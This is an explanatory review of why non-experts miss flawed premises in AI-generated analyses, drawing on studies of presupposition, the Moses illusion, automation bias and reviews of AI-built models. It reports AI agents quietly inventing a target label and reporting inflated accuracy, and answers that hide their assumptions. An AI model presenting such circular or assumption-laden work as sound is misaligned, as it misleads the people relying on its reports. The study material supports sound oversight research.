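# Why non-experts miss flawed premises in AI-generated analysis, and workflows meant to catch them

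## What a flawed premise is and how it enters an AI analysis

People now use AI assistants for analysis they could not do themselves. For example, a shop owner might ask a chatbot whether an advertisement paid for itself, or a designer might have an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps with little supervision, build a statistical model. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use involved work outside the user's own occupation. The assistants run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent text of their own. Their reports can look finished and still rest on something untrue, and a user who could not have written the report may be unable to tell. This has led to interest in workflows, the ordered steps from a question to an accepted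 answer, that include a step for catching such errors before anyone acts on them.

A *premise* is a statement that an analysis takes as true and that its conclusion depends on. Some premises are stated in the text, but many are left out because whoever wrote the question or the answer took them for granted. A premise is flawed when it is false or when nothing available to the analyst supports it.

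### An invented example: the July email campaign

In an invented example, a shop owner spends $2,000 on a series of emails to customers in July. Afterwards, the owner gives an AI assistant a table of the shop's monthly orders, profit per order and campaign cost, and asks how much the July campaign raised sales. The table shows 1,000 orders in June and 1,300 in July, at $10 profit per order. The assistant reports that the campaign added 300 orders, a rise of 30%, and that these brought in $3,000, which is $1,000 more than the campaign cost.

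The same table shows that orders rose from 1,000 in June to 1,280 in July last year, when the shop ran no campaign. If orders would have risen the same way this summer without the emails, the emails account for only about 20 orders, which brought in $200, and the campaign lost $1,800.

| | Compared with June | Compared with last year's rise |
|---|---|---|
| July orders expected without the campaign | 1,000 | 1,280 |
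| Orders credited to the campaign | 300 | 20 |
| Profit on those orders | $3,000 | $200 |
| Cost of the campaign | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Result | gain of $1,000 | loss of $1,800 |

The campaign's result depends on *B*, the number of orders July would have brought without the emails, which no sales table can contain. In dollars, the result is 10 × (1,300 − *B*) − 2,000. The assistant's report implicitly assumes that *B* is 1,000, June's figure. Last year's pattern suggests 1,280. That is also a premise, and it could be wrong (perhaps a competitor closed for repairs last July), so the figure of 20 extra orders is only approximate. But the campaign breaks even at *B* = 1,100, so the ordinary summer rise would have had to shrink from 280 orders to fewer than 100 for the emails to make money.

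Suppose a careful reader now checks the report line by line against the table. Orders rose from 1,000 in June to 1,300 in July, an increase of 300, or 30%. Three hundred times $10 is $3,000, and subtracting $2,000 leaves $1,000. Even the sentence that credits the campaign seems to pass, since the reader looks for 300 and finds it. The check misses the flaw because the flaw is a comparison the assistant never made, and the reader is checking only what is in the report.

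### How a flawed premise differs from other errors

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as *valid* when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as *sound* when it is valid and its premises are true. The shop report's argument is valid but unsound. Its premises are that orders rose by 300 and that they would not have risen without the campaign, and its conclusion is that the campaign added 300 orders. The second premise is false, and the report leaves it out. The encyclopedia's article also points out that a bad argument can have a true conclusion, so finding a flawed premise removes the support for an answer without showing that the answer is wrong. In the shop example, last year's figures were needed to show that the answer was wrong.

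Most other errors in AI output are easier for a reader to find. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) lists many types of error, including factual errors such as a wrong date, referential errors, where a model fabricates a source or attributes it wrongly, and logical errors, where a step in the reasoning is invalid. If the shop report had put June at 1,100 orders, a reader could have caught the mistake by looking at the table. A reader can catch a faulty subtraction with a calculator, and can usually find out by searching that an industry survey does not exist. The paper also lists inferential errors, in which good premises lead to a bad conclusion, whereas an analysis with a flawed premise reasons properly from a bad start.

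The line between a wrong fact and a flawed premise is not sharp, because a wrong fact becomes a flawed premise as soon as a conclusion depends on it. A workflow needs the kind of check that would find the error, and proofreading is the wrong check for a premise that nobody wrote down. Such a premise is often a *silent flaw*, one that produces no error message, failed test or odd-looking result. For example, a 30% rise in sales after a campaign looks like the campaign's effect, even if something else caused it. Some flawed premises are easier to notice. Most shop owners would find it strange if a report blamed friendly emails for a seasonal slump of 30%.

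### How the premise gets in

A flawed premise may enter an analysis through the user's question. In linguistics, a presupposition is information that a speaker marks as taken for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many ordinary words and constructions that trigger one. For example, "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China once stockpiled them. Presuppositions usually survive when a statement becomes a question. Someone who asks "Was it the knave that stole the tarts?" leaves open who the thief was but takes the theft for granted. Here, a *false presupposition* means a false premise that the wording of the user's question introduces.

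*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) collected real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found a false presupposition in about a quarter of them. One person asked how power plants store current, but they do not store it; the grid has to balance supply and demand continuously. Another asked what uses up the missing 70 gigabytes on a one-terabyte disk, although nothing is missing and the two figures use different units. Some of the hardest cases to spot presuppose a cause. Someone asked why the modern, high-tech world cannot reproduce Roman concrete. A respondent might start listing technical obstacles, but the forum's favoured reply was that the recipe had been lost and technology had nothing to do with it. The shop owner's question, "How much did the campaign raise sales?", similarly assumes that the campaign raised them. It invites a number when it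 would be more useful to question that assumption.

The AI may also introduce the premise itself, as an *AI-supplied assumption* that fills a gap in the request or the data. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines such assumptions precisely for computer code, and the definition carries over well to other analysis: the request does not state the assumption, the output is built as if it were true, and at least one alternative would satisfy the request equally well but produce a meaningfully different result. In Wu's main example, a developer asks for a login system that checks credentials, and the model writes one that protects passwords with MD5, an outdated and weak method. The login system passes every functional test, so Wu calls such output "working-but-wrong". Across 180 programming tasks, Wu counted an average of 3.8 unstated assumptions per task, and at least two in every task.

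Using June as the baseline for July meets all three of Wu's conditions. The owner never asked for it, the report depends on it, and using last year's rise instead would have changed the answer from 300 to 20. A real system, AgentPoirot, made a similar mistake in a test reported in *DataSage* (2025), which presents a newer data-analysis system. Given regional sales figures, AgentPoirot found a sharp drop in northern China in early February and attributed it to random variation. The paper traces such failures to missing background knowledge, including knowledge of seasonal patterns. The Lunar New Year, which falls between late January and late February, is a likely candidate for the cause of this drop.

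Gaps of this sort are normal in requests, and filling them is often harmless. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a problem underspecified when the known facts allow more than one answer. For example, an animal known only to swim may be a penguin or a dolphin. The paper also reports results on MediQ, a test built from medical cases with information held back, where a mid-sized model picked the right answer in roughly 60–70% of cases from the incomplete description alone. When guesses are right most of the time, users have little reason to look for the wrong ones.

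Good sourcing does not reveal the guess either. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They examined logs from three junior researchers who had reworded their questions after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording included information missing from the first. The team then removed details of that kind from benchmark questions, in one case replacing a class of anti-inflammatory drugs with "pain relievers". The agents' answers now covered less of what the original question called for, and in most runs the agents gave no sign that anything was missing. Yet the cited documents supported the claims about as well as before. A reader who checked every citation could find accurate support for the claims without discovering that the report answered a somewhat different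 question.

In other cases, the data cannot answer the question. Ma and colleagues studied such a case by asking 20 professionals at a large technology company to use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The dataset had no record of who had left, and the written instructions pointed this out. When the researchers simply gave the agent the instructions, it made up a rule for combining some of the columns into a label for "left", then trained a model to predict that label from the same columns. The model's accuracy was about 0.90 or higher, but this measured how well it reproduced the agent's rule, not how well it predicted who would leave. Of the 15 participants whose work included a trained model, 11 submitted one with this circularity.

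Questions about causes are especially prone to this, because a table records what happened and the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a review of systems that draw conclusions from tables, notes that causal conclusions depend on assumptions about the process that produced the data. It recommends that systems state those assumptions, test them against the data where possible, and leave the rest for the user to judge. If the shop had opened only this January, there would be no earlier July for comparison, and the honest answer would be that the table cannot separate the effect of the emails from that of the season. The owner could get the missing data next time by emailing a randomly chosen half of the customers and comparing the two halves.

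The three routes often overlap, since an AI tends to fill gaps in the data with assumptions. It still helps to identify which route a flaw took, because the repairs differ: rewording the question, replacing the assumption, or collecting the missing data.

### Who counts as a non-expert, and how to score a reviewer

A *non-expert* is a person without working knowledge of a task's subject or method, whatever their skill elsewhere. The shop owner may know more about selling by email than any statistician and still be a non-expert at estimating what a campaign caused. The marketing and sales staff who reviewed data analyses in Virk and Liu's *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) were also non-experts. They used such data at work but had no professional experience in data science. Job titles are a poor guide to expertise. Ma and colleagues sorted their participants by self-rated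 experience and confidence in the skills the task required, and the eight who qualified as experts were the five data scientists, two product managers and a software engineer.

Two numbers measure how well a reviewer, human or AI, detects flaws. The *catch rate* is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. If a reviewer gets ten flawed reports and ten sound ones, and flags six of the flawed and three of the sound, the catch rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 30%. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. A test therefore needs sound cases as well as flawed ones, and it helps to separate silent flaws from obvious ones. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, did both: each of its 36 participants received two tasks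 with a silent defect, two with a blatant defect and two with none. Accepting AI output that is wrong is called *over-reliance*, as when the shop owner books a second campaign because of the first report.

### Where a workflow can stop the flaw

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports what software developers said they do before, during and after an agent's run. A flawed premise can likewise be caught at several points. A *premise check*, a separate step that tests the assumptions in a request or plan before the AI writes the answer, could ask whether the campaign raised sales at all. The AI could also ask the user a *clarifying question* to settle something the request leaves open, such as what July is normally like. Once there is a plan, the owner or a second program might read "compare July with June" and object before any figures are produced. The answer itself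 can state its assumptions, including that July would otherwise have matched June. The interface can add *cognitive forcing*, a step that makes the user commit to a judgement before accepting the output, such as writing down how many orders a July without emails would bring. Finally, a colleague or another AI can review the finished report, but they have to think of last year's figures without any prompt from the text.

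## Why non-experts miss a flawed premise

To catch a flawed premise, a reader has to notice that the analysis relies on it, doubt it, test it correctly, and act on the result. In the shop example, the owner would have to notice that the report treats June as a stand-in for an ordinary July, wonder whether that is reasonable, find last year's figures and compare them properly, and then decide against a second campaign.

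A non-expert must succeed at all four steps to catch the flaw, so the chance of catching it is the product of the chances of success at each step. The invented numbers below illustrate how quickly that chance falls.

| Step | Non-expert | Expert | What the step mostly draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the premise | 0.5 | 0.8 | Knowing what this kind of analysis usually assumes |
| Doubt it | 0.5 | 0.8 | Knowing what is normal in the subject; trust in the AI |
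| Test it correctly | 0.4 | 0.9 | Knowledge of the subject and the method |
| Act on the result | 0.8 | 0.9 | Motivation, time, authority to say no |
| All four | 0.08 | 0.52 | |

Each figure is the chance of passing a step for someone who has passed the earlier ones, so the figures can be multiplied even though the steps affect one another. The non-expert in this example does tolerably at every step but catches only 8% of flawed premises. The expert catches about 6.5 times as many, and the largest part of that advantage comes from testing. Perfecting the noticing step alone would raise the non-expert's rate to only 16%, and perfecting the testing step alone would raise it to only 20%.

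The expert in the table misses nearly half the flaws, and experts may miss even more in practice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

### Noticing the premise

Ordinary conversation makes flawed premises harder to notice. The philosopher David Lewis described a rule of *accommodation* in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). If someone says something that makes sense only given a presupposition not yet established, that presupposition then becomes part of the conversation, within limits, unless someone objects. For example, "Even George Lakoff could win" makes sense only if Lakoff is not a leading candidate. Listeners who had no view on his chances will usually accept that and carry on.

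The shop owner assumed in the question that the campaign raised sales, and that assumption likewise stands unless the assistant challenges it. When the assistant replies with a figure, the owner can easily take it as confirmation of their own assumption.

Accommodation spares people from spelling out everything they take for granted, but it can also reduce scrutiny. *The "exaptation" of linguistic implicit strategies*, an article on presupposition and persuasion, argues that listeners give less attention to information that a speaker presents as already known. They can therefore miss a doubtful claim inside a question, even if they would notice it as a plain statement.

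The best-known demonstration is the *Moses illusion*. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although in the Bible Noah took them. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarises the original 1981 experiments by Erickson and Mattson, who warned participants that some questions might be faulty. Participants still answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, despite knowing the relevant facts. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into true-or-false statements with the wrong name at the front, the figure fell to 26.5%. This fits the idea that presentation affects whether people notice an error, but the format and word order changed together, so the result does not show which change helped.

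Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice the mistake but answer anyway out of politeness, by offering "can't say" as an answer to every question. In their first experiment, 98 students answered 40 questions, half of them faulty. The students chose "can't say" for 39% of the faulty questions (the catch rate) and 11% of the sound ones (the false alarm rate). They gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the faulty questions.

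In a second experiment, 200 people online took the quiz and then answered direct questions about the facts, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark. The illusion occurred on 54% of faulty questions overall and on 52% when the researchers counted only cases where the person had supplied the right fact, so ignorance explained almost none of it. Money also made little difference. Students who gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 for each wrong one, with a maximum of €12, still fell for 40% of the faulty questions, compared with 48% for students with no money at stake.

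Expertise gives partial protection. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history questions such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (they were searching for gold). The students missed fewer errors in their own field than in the other one, but they still missed some, even when the wrong word was bold and underlined. Evidently, knowledgeable readers do not always compare a premise with what they know.

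These are quick trivia questions, and someone about to spend $2,000 has more reason to read slowly. But the AI user's task is harder in one way, because "Moses" appears in the question, while the shop report never mentions that June stands in for July. Analysts learn to look for the missing comparison, but most other people have never had a reason to.

### Doubting it

A reader may see a clearly stated premise and find nothing odd about it. Researchers on the Moses illusion explain this with a two-stage account, which *The Moses illusion* quotes from Park and Reder (2003). Readers first make a rough comparison with memory, and they inspect the wording carefully only if that comparison flags a possible mismatch. Moses passes the rough comparison because he resembles Noah, who was also an Old Testament figure given divine commands involving water. When experimenters asked about Nixon instead,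 the illusion disappeared.

By the same reasoning, the most dangerous premises are those that nearly fit. June is a natural month to compare with July because it comes just before it. If the assistant had compared July with a month when the shop was closed for repairs, the owner would have objected at once. Language models may make such premises more common because they have learned to write what usually comes next in similar texts.

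Doubt also depends on how often the reader expects to find something wrong. Psychologists have found that in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the first experiment on this *low-prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

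People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from everything else (lower *sensitivity*) or because they want more evidence before reporting one (a stricter *criterion*). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished and that the true effect is smaller.

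False premises seem to follow the same pattern. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) found that people caught more of the errors in questions when errors were more common. It also found that people who missed an error became more likely to use it later when answering a general knowledge question. A shop owner who accepts that emails raise July sales by 30% may use that figure in next year's budget.

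Readers may therefore be less suspicious of an assistant that rarely errs. The total number of missed flaws can still fall. At Wolfe's rates, people would miss 35 targets if 1,000 images contained 500, and 3 if they contained 10. But a reviewer becomes less likely to catch each remaining flaw, which matters if a single flaw can do great damage.

How far this applies to AI analysis is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right. Someone who accepts a report with a hidden flaw usually never finds out, which might weaken the effect. But every report that causes no visible trouble may feel like confirmation that the AI was right.

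*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, adds to the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among several obstacles to overseeing AI agents, along with *anchoring*, in which people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Researchers observed automation bias in trained professionals long before chatbots existed. *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion essay Stein wrote with the help of AI tools, mentions physicians who changed correct diagnoses to incorrect ones after consulting a decision-support system, and pilots who followed false alerts that contradicted their instruments. Stein concedes that checking less carefully is often efficient, since checking an AI's answer can take longer than producing it.

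### Testing it

Once a reader doubts a premise, knowledge of the subject and the method matters most. The shop owner has to realise that last July's figures are relevant, know to compare the June-to-July rise, and judge whether last year was typical. An owner without this knowledge may run the wrong test, such as adding up the orders again, which would confirm the report's arithmetic and leave the owner more confident in a false conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, but readers can't use either to judge an unstated premise.

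People who do not know how to test a premise may not realise that they lack this skill. In *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave people tests of humour, grammar and logic and asked them how well they had done. Those in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning described a dual burden, in which a lack of skill leads people to wrong answers and also keeps them from recognising the errors.

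Critics object that much of this pattern would appear no matter how well people knew their own abilities. The bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile by definition, and the top quarter about the 88th. If self-ratings had nothing to do with skill and everyone guessed the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter would overrate themselves by 50 points and the top quarter would underrate themselves by 26. The essay *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* makes a version of this objection. The effect is the gap between people's guesses and their scores, and the usual chart plots that gap against the same scores, so a relationship between the two is partly built in. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, note that the original studies also found high performers underestimating themselves, which the statistical account predicts. Kruger and Dunning attributed that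 underestimation to skilled people assuming that others are like them.

Even if the objection holds, the low scorers did overrate themselves. But the gap between their self-ratings and their scores cannot show by itself that incompetence destroys insight into one's own ability. Kruger and Dunning reported further analyses linking the misjudgement to poorer insight. The dispute matters less for workflow design, because if self-ratings barely track skill, asking users whether they feel able to check a report is a poor safeguard under either explanation.

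### Acting on a doubt

A user who cannot settle a doubt about an AI's answer can still decline to rely on it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people do so. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and were free to answer "I don't know". Some could also see advice from a language model. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong, so that relying on it could not count as sensible delegation.

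In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions that people declined.

| Experiment | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
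| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice appeared unasked) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

People with access to the AI almost never answered "I don't know", whether they requested its advice or it appeared automatically. Among those not paid for accuracy, people without AI correctly answered 27.5% of questions, and people with AI 9.2%. The AI group attempted more questions and still got fewer right, so some of them must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without AI. Average confidence, measured only in the second experiment, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

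The confidence ratings suggest that the problem began before these participants decided to act, because most of them seem never to have felt much doubt. People suppressing a doubt would presumably have reported less confidence than people who had no advice.

When AI was available, paying participants for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17% in the second experiment, from 11% to 16% in the third and from 7% to 14% in the fourth. In the two experiments where participants chose whether to see the AI's advice, those paid for accuracy also asked for it less often. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their capacity to do so. Paid participants with AI were still right only about half as often as paid participants without it, so small rewards recovered only part of the loss.

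Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether "I don't know" answers would fall as far as they did in these experiments if the assistant were usually right. Deferring to such an assistant would often be the better choice. The experiments were also limited to questions about film details, where participants had little to lose and no document to examine.

Evidence from everyday use is weaker but closer to the shop owner's situation. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, based its *AI Fluency Index* (2026) on 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. It used Claude models to classify whether each conversation showed any of 11 behaviours that it associates with skilled use. In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in those conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely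 to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning.

Finished-looking work may discourage questions. If so, the drop in pointing out missing context would be especially worrying, because flawed premises often involve missing context. Anthropic also offers other explanations. People may check the work outside the conversation, by running the program or showing the document to a colleague. Artifacts may also come up more often in tasks where exact facts matter less, such as designing an interface. The data are correlational, so they cannot show that producing an artifact makes anyone less critical, and the differences are small.

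### Do people use AI most where they can check it least?

The psychology described so far applies to experts too. Stein argues that AI makes matters worse by changing who relies on automation. Pilots and physicians who trust a machine too much still have the training to recognise an absurd result, but a small business owner who asks for a spreadsheet formula may not know what a sound one looks like. If people turn to AI mainly for work they cannot do themselves, then the more help they need, the less able they are to check it.

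The effect on a group's catch rate can be large. Suppose 100 experts and 100 non-experts face the same task, with the catch rates from the invented table. If all of them used AI, the average catch rate would be 30%. If only 20 of the experts and 80 of the non-experts used it, the average among users would fall to about 17%, even though nobody had become worse at checking. A study that recruits equal numbers of experts and non-experts could therefore overstate how often actual users catch flaws.

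The argument assumes that people use AI most where they know least, and the evidence for that is mixed. By the estimate cited earlier, more than four-fifths of workplace ChatGPT use falls within the user's own occupation. But occupation is a loose measure of competence. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts over-rely on AI too, particularly just outside their expertise, as when an experienced developer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar programming language. Someone in that position may have a professional's confidence without the specific knowledge to justify it.

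The argument also treats knowledge as a single quantity, but different flaws take different knowledge to spot, and some take hardly any. The data in the staff-turnover task contained no record of who had left. A manager with no training in statistics could have asked how the model learned to recognise leavers. That requires only the habit of wondering where a number came from, although answering the question takes some care.

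Other flaws require knowledge of the business, and the best-informed person available may be a non-expert in method. The shop owner has lived through several Julys and may know that summer is busy. A visiting statistician would know to ask about the season but might not know the answer. Suppose, in the invented table, that the owner's chance of testing the June premise correctly is 0.9 and the other figures for a non-expert stay the same. The owner's overall chance rises from 0.08 to 0.18. If the statistician's chance of testing it correctly is 0.4, their overall chance falls from 0.52 to 0.23. The owner's main difficulty is then noticing and doubting the premise, which someone else can help with. A workflow that asks the owner the right question could therefore draw out much of what the owner already knows.

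The selection argument is therefore strongest for flaws in method, such as a circular model or a misused statistical test, when the user has no training or experience that would make the result look strange. It is much weaker for flaws that contradict something the user knows about their own customers, staff or trade.

### Does regular help from AI weaken unaided judgement?

People might learn from an AI's explanations and get better at checking over time, or they might lose practice. Mitchell and colleagues connect the second possibility to an old observation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. They add that users who start out with AI may never develop the skills that oversight requires.

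*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. In each of three sessions, participants rated four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and rated them again. They then judged new items without help. The researchers had already removed the items their system got wrong, so the chatbot's advice was good.

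With the chatbot's help, participants' accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average. They then judged new items without help, and their accuracy on these fell over the month, ending 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from participants accepting more fake items as real, while accuracy on real items held steady.

Another result counts against a lasting loss of judgement. Participants also judged items at the start of each session, before using the AI, and there the decline was 6.8 points, small enough to be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains at least part of the larger drop, and that people partly recovered between sessions. The study had no group that did the same task without AI, so it cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of a month of repetitive judgements.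 Of the 105 people who enrolled, 28 dropped out, and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks.

Participants also showed no sign of learning, as their accuracy before using the AI did not improve over the month. Yet 18 of the 67 began as sceptics and came to feel that the AI was teaching them to spot false news. An exploratory analysis found that people were later better at detecting fakes unaided when the chatbot had asked guiding questions, and worse when it had asked how confident they were. These are correlations from a small sample, with many strategies compared at once, so they are better treated as ideas for an experiment than as advice for designers.

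## How many flaws people catch when they review AI analysis

Three recent studies counted how often people caught flaws in AI-generated analysis or code. The participants were marketing staff reading sales analyses, technology workers building a model with an AI agent, and programmers checking an agent's code. In all three, people often accepted seriously flawed work. This finding is in some tension with a larger body of research in which less skilled workers gained the most from AI.

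### Marketing staff reading sales analyses

Virk and Liu recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development. Each read eight analyses of 27 weeks of data from a fictional television company and listed any shortcomings, including missing steps. For each analysis, an AI model wrote and ran code, then described its methods and results in plain language. The researchers hid the code and corrected the descriptions where they did not match it.

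The participants had good reasons to check the analysis carefully. A highlighted note on every task warned them that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. They had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in base pay.

Even so, the group caught no flaw consistently. Many of the flaws found were noticed by only one of the ten people, and some flaws that could have led to a bad decision were missed by all ten. The table gives four examples.

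| Question for the AI | Flaw in its analysis | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| How much would sales rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200? | It tested only $1,000 | 5 of 10 |
| Why did sales peak on certain dates? | It ignored holidays and seasons | A minority |
| Which new variables would help predict sales? | It left out useful ones | Nobody |
| Which prices, advertising levels and so on would maximise sales? | It considered only levels the company had already tried | Nobody |

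The holiday flaw is the most telling, because nobody needs statistics to know that people buy more at certain times of year. Virk and Liu conclude that participants struggled to apply their marketing knowledge, or even ordinary critical thinking, in an unfamiliar technical setting.

Participants flagged stated errors more often than omissions, such as the missing comparison in the shop report, which readers have to think of unprompted. Half the participants objected to the single price, which they could spot by comparing the answer with the question, since the question mentioned a range. The question about peaks in sales, by contrast, did not mention holidays. Virk and Liu then tested whether a clearer layout and a list of alternatives would help, and the results were mixed.

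Some of the flaws are open to dispute. The last one in the table may not be a flaw, because a model built on past data has little basis for estimates outside the range of those data. The researchers had also asked the AI to stay within "reasonable ranges". Participants who accepted that analysis may have been right.

Every analysis contained at least one flaw, so the survey could not measure a false alarm rate, but some complaints were certainly mistaken. For example, one participant wanted the AI to use more data for testing its model than for training it, the reverse of normal practice.

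Ten people is also a small sample. If a quarter of all marketing professionals would notice a particular flaw, there is still about a 6% chance that nobody in a random group of ten would notice it. The survey is therefore better evidence that such reviewers miss flaws than of how often they miss them. The AI was Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but that alone would not make people better at noticing the ones that remain.

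### How a circular model can look accurate

In the staff-turnover study, Ma and colleagues watched 20 professionals produce an analysis with AI instead of reviewing a finished one. The group included five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. All used the GitHub Copilot agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and thought aloud as they worked. The task came from a real hiring test that gave applicants several days, but participants had 30 minutes.

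The circularity in most of their models is a form of *label leakage*. The *label* is what a machine learning model learns to predict, here whether someone left, and the *features* are the columns it uses to predict it. Label leakage occurs when the features contain information about the label that would not be available in real use. The invented table below shows an example with six employees.

| Employee | After-hours work (hours a week) | Meetings (hours a week) | Label the AI makes up | Model's prediction | What really happened (not in the data) |
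|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 20 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| Ben | 12 | 22 | Left | Left | Left |
| Cleo | 3 | 8 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| Dan | 2 | 15 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |
| Eve | 11 | 21 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| Femi | 4 | 12 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |

1. The AI has no record of who left, so it assumes that overworked people leave. It adds up the two columns of hours and labels everyone with a total above 30 as "left".
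2. It trains a model to predict that label from the same two columns.
3. The model learns the rule and matches the label for all six people, so the AI reports an accuracy of 100%.
4. In reality, the model is right about only three of the six, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Nobody can calculate the last figure from the dataset, because it has no column recording what really happened. Testing the model on rows it has not seen, as data scientists normally do, does not help either, because the AI labelled those rows with the same rule.

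Some apparent fixes leave the problem in place. If the AI deletes the column of totals, the model can still calculate them from the two columns that were added together. If the AI flips one label in ten at random, a model that has learned the rule perfectly will score about 90%. That score looks more believable than 100%, but the model is no better at predicting who will leave.

Ma and colleagues' graders accepted models that used earlier weeks of data to predict a label from a later week. Such a model has to forecast something that isn't already in its input. But if the label still depends on long hours, the model's accuracy measures how well it forecasts long hours. The company needs records of actual departures to test whether the model can predict them.

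### Finished work and understood work

Besides checking for leakage, the researchers graded how complete and valid each notebook (a document that combines code, results and text) was. They also used five questions, on topics such as the missing label and the model's features, to assess whether participants understood what they had made.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the full analysis and produced example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
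| Average validity score | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which features the model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Label leakage, among those who trained a model | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Non-experts' notebooks were, on average, about 15 percentage points more complete than experts'. Experts understood their work better, but the differences in validity and leakage are too small to mean much with so few people.

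None of the 11 people whose models had label leakage noticed it. This is partly a selection effect, because anyone who noticed in time would probably have fixed the model and not been counted in the 11. Only two participants in the study showed that they understood the problem, and both were data scientists. Two non-experts had models without leakage, but apparently neither knew they had avoided it.

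Two designers submitted notebooks with every required part and scored zero for understanding. One had sent the agent only two prompts, the first containing the whole brief and the second asking whether the result met the requirements. The other had tried to read the agent's responses line by line, and a third designer also kept reading, but reading more did not give them the knowledge to question the output. The third admitted, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues".

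Because of the time limit, participants who took time to understand the work finished less of it. The seven with the highest understanding scores completed 30% of their notebooks on average, compared with 76% for the eleven with lower scores. With several days, the first group might have finished and the second might have gone back to check. Experts who handed most of the work to the agent did not necessarily understand it either, and three of the eight scored zero on understanding. One of them split the work among three agents and ran out of time before reviewing the output.

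Confidence was a poor guide to quality here too. Participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI at the start were more confident in their output at the end (correlation 0.68), but the graders did not rate their notebooks any higher.

### Finding planted flaws without AI

After the main task, Ma and colleagues gave the same 20 people a plan and a finished notebook from a different analysis that examined which employees had adopted an AI tool. Participants had to improve the plan and criticise the notebook without AI. The researchers had planted eight flaws, five in both documents and three only in the notebook.

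| Planted flaw | Noticed by (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Removed people who did not use the tool from the data | 14 |
| Measured adoption in only one way | 12 |
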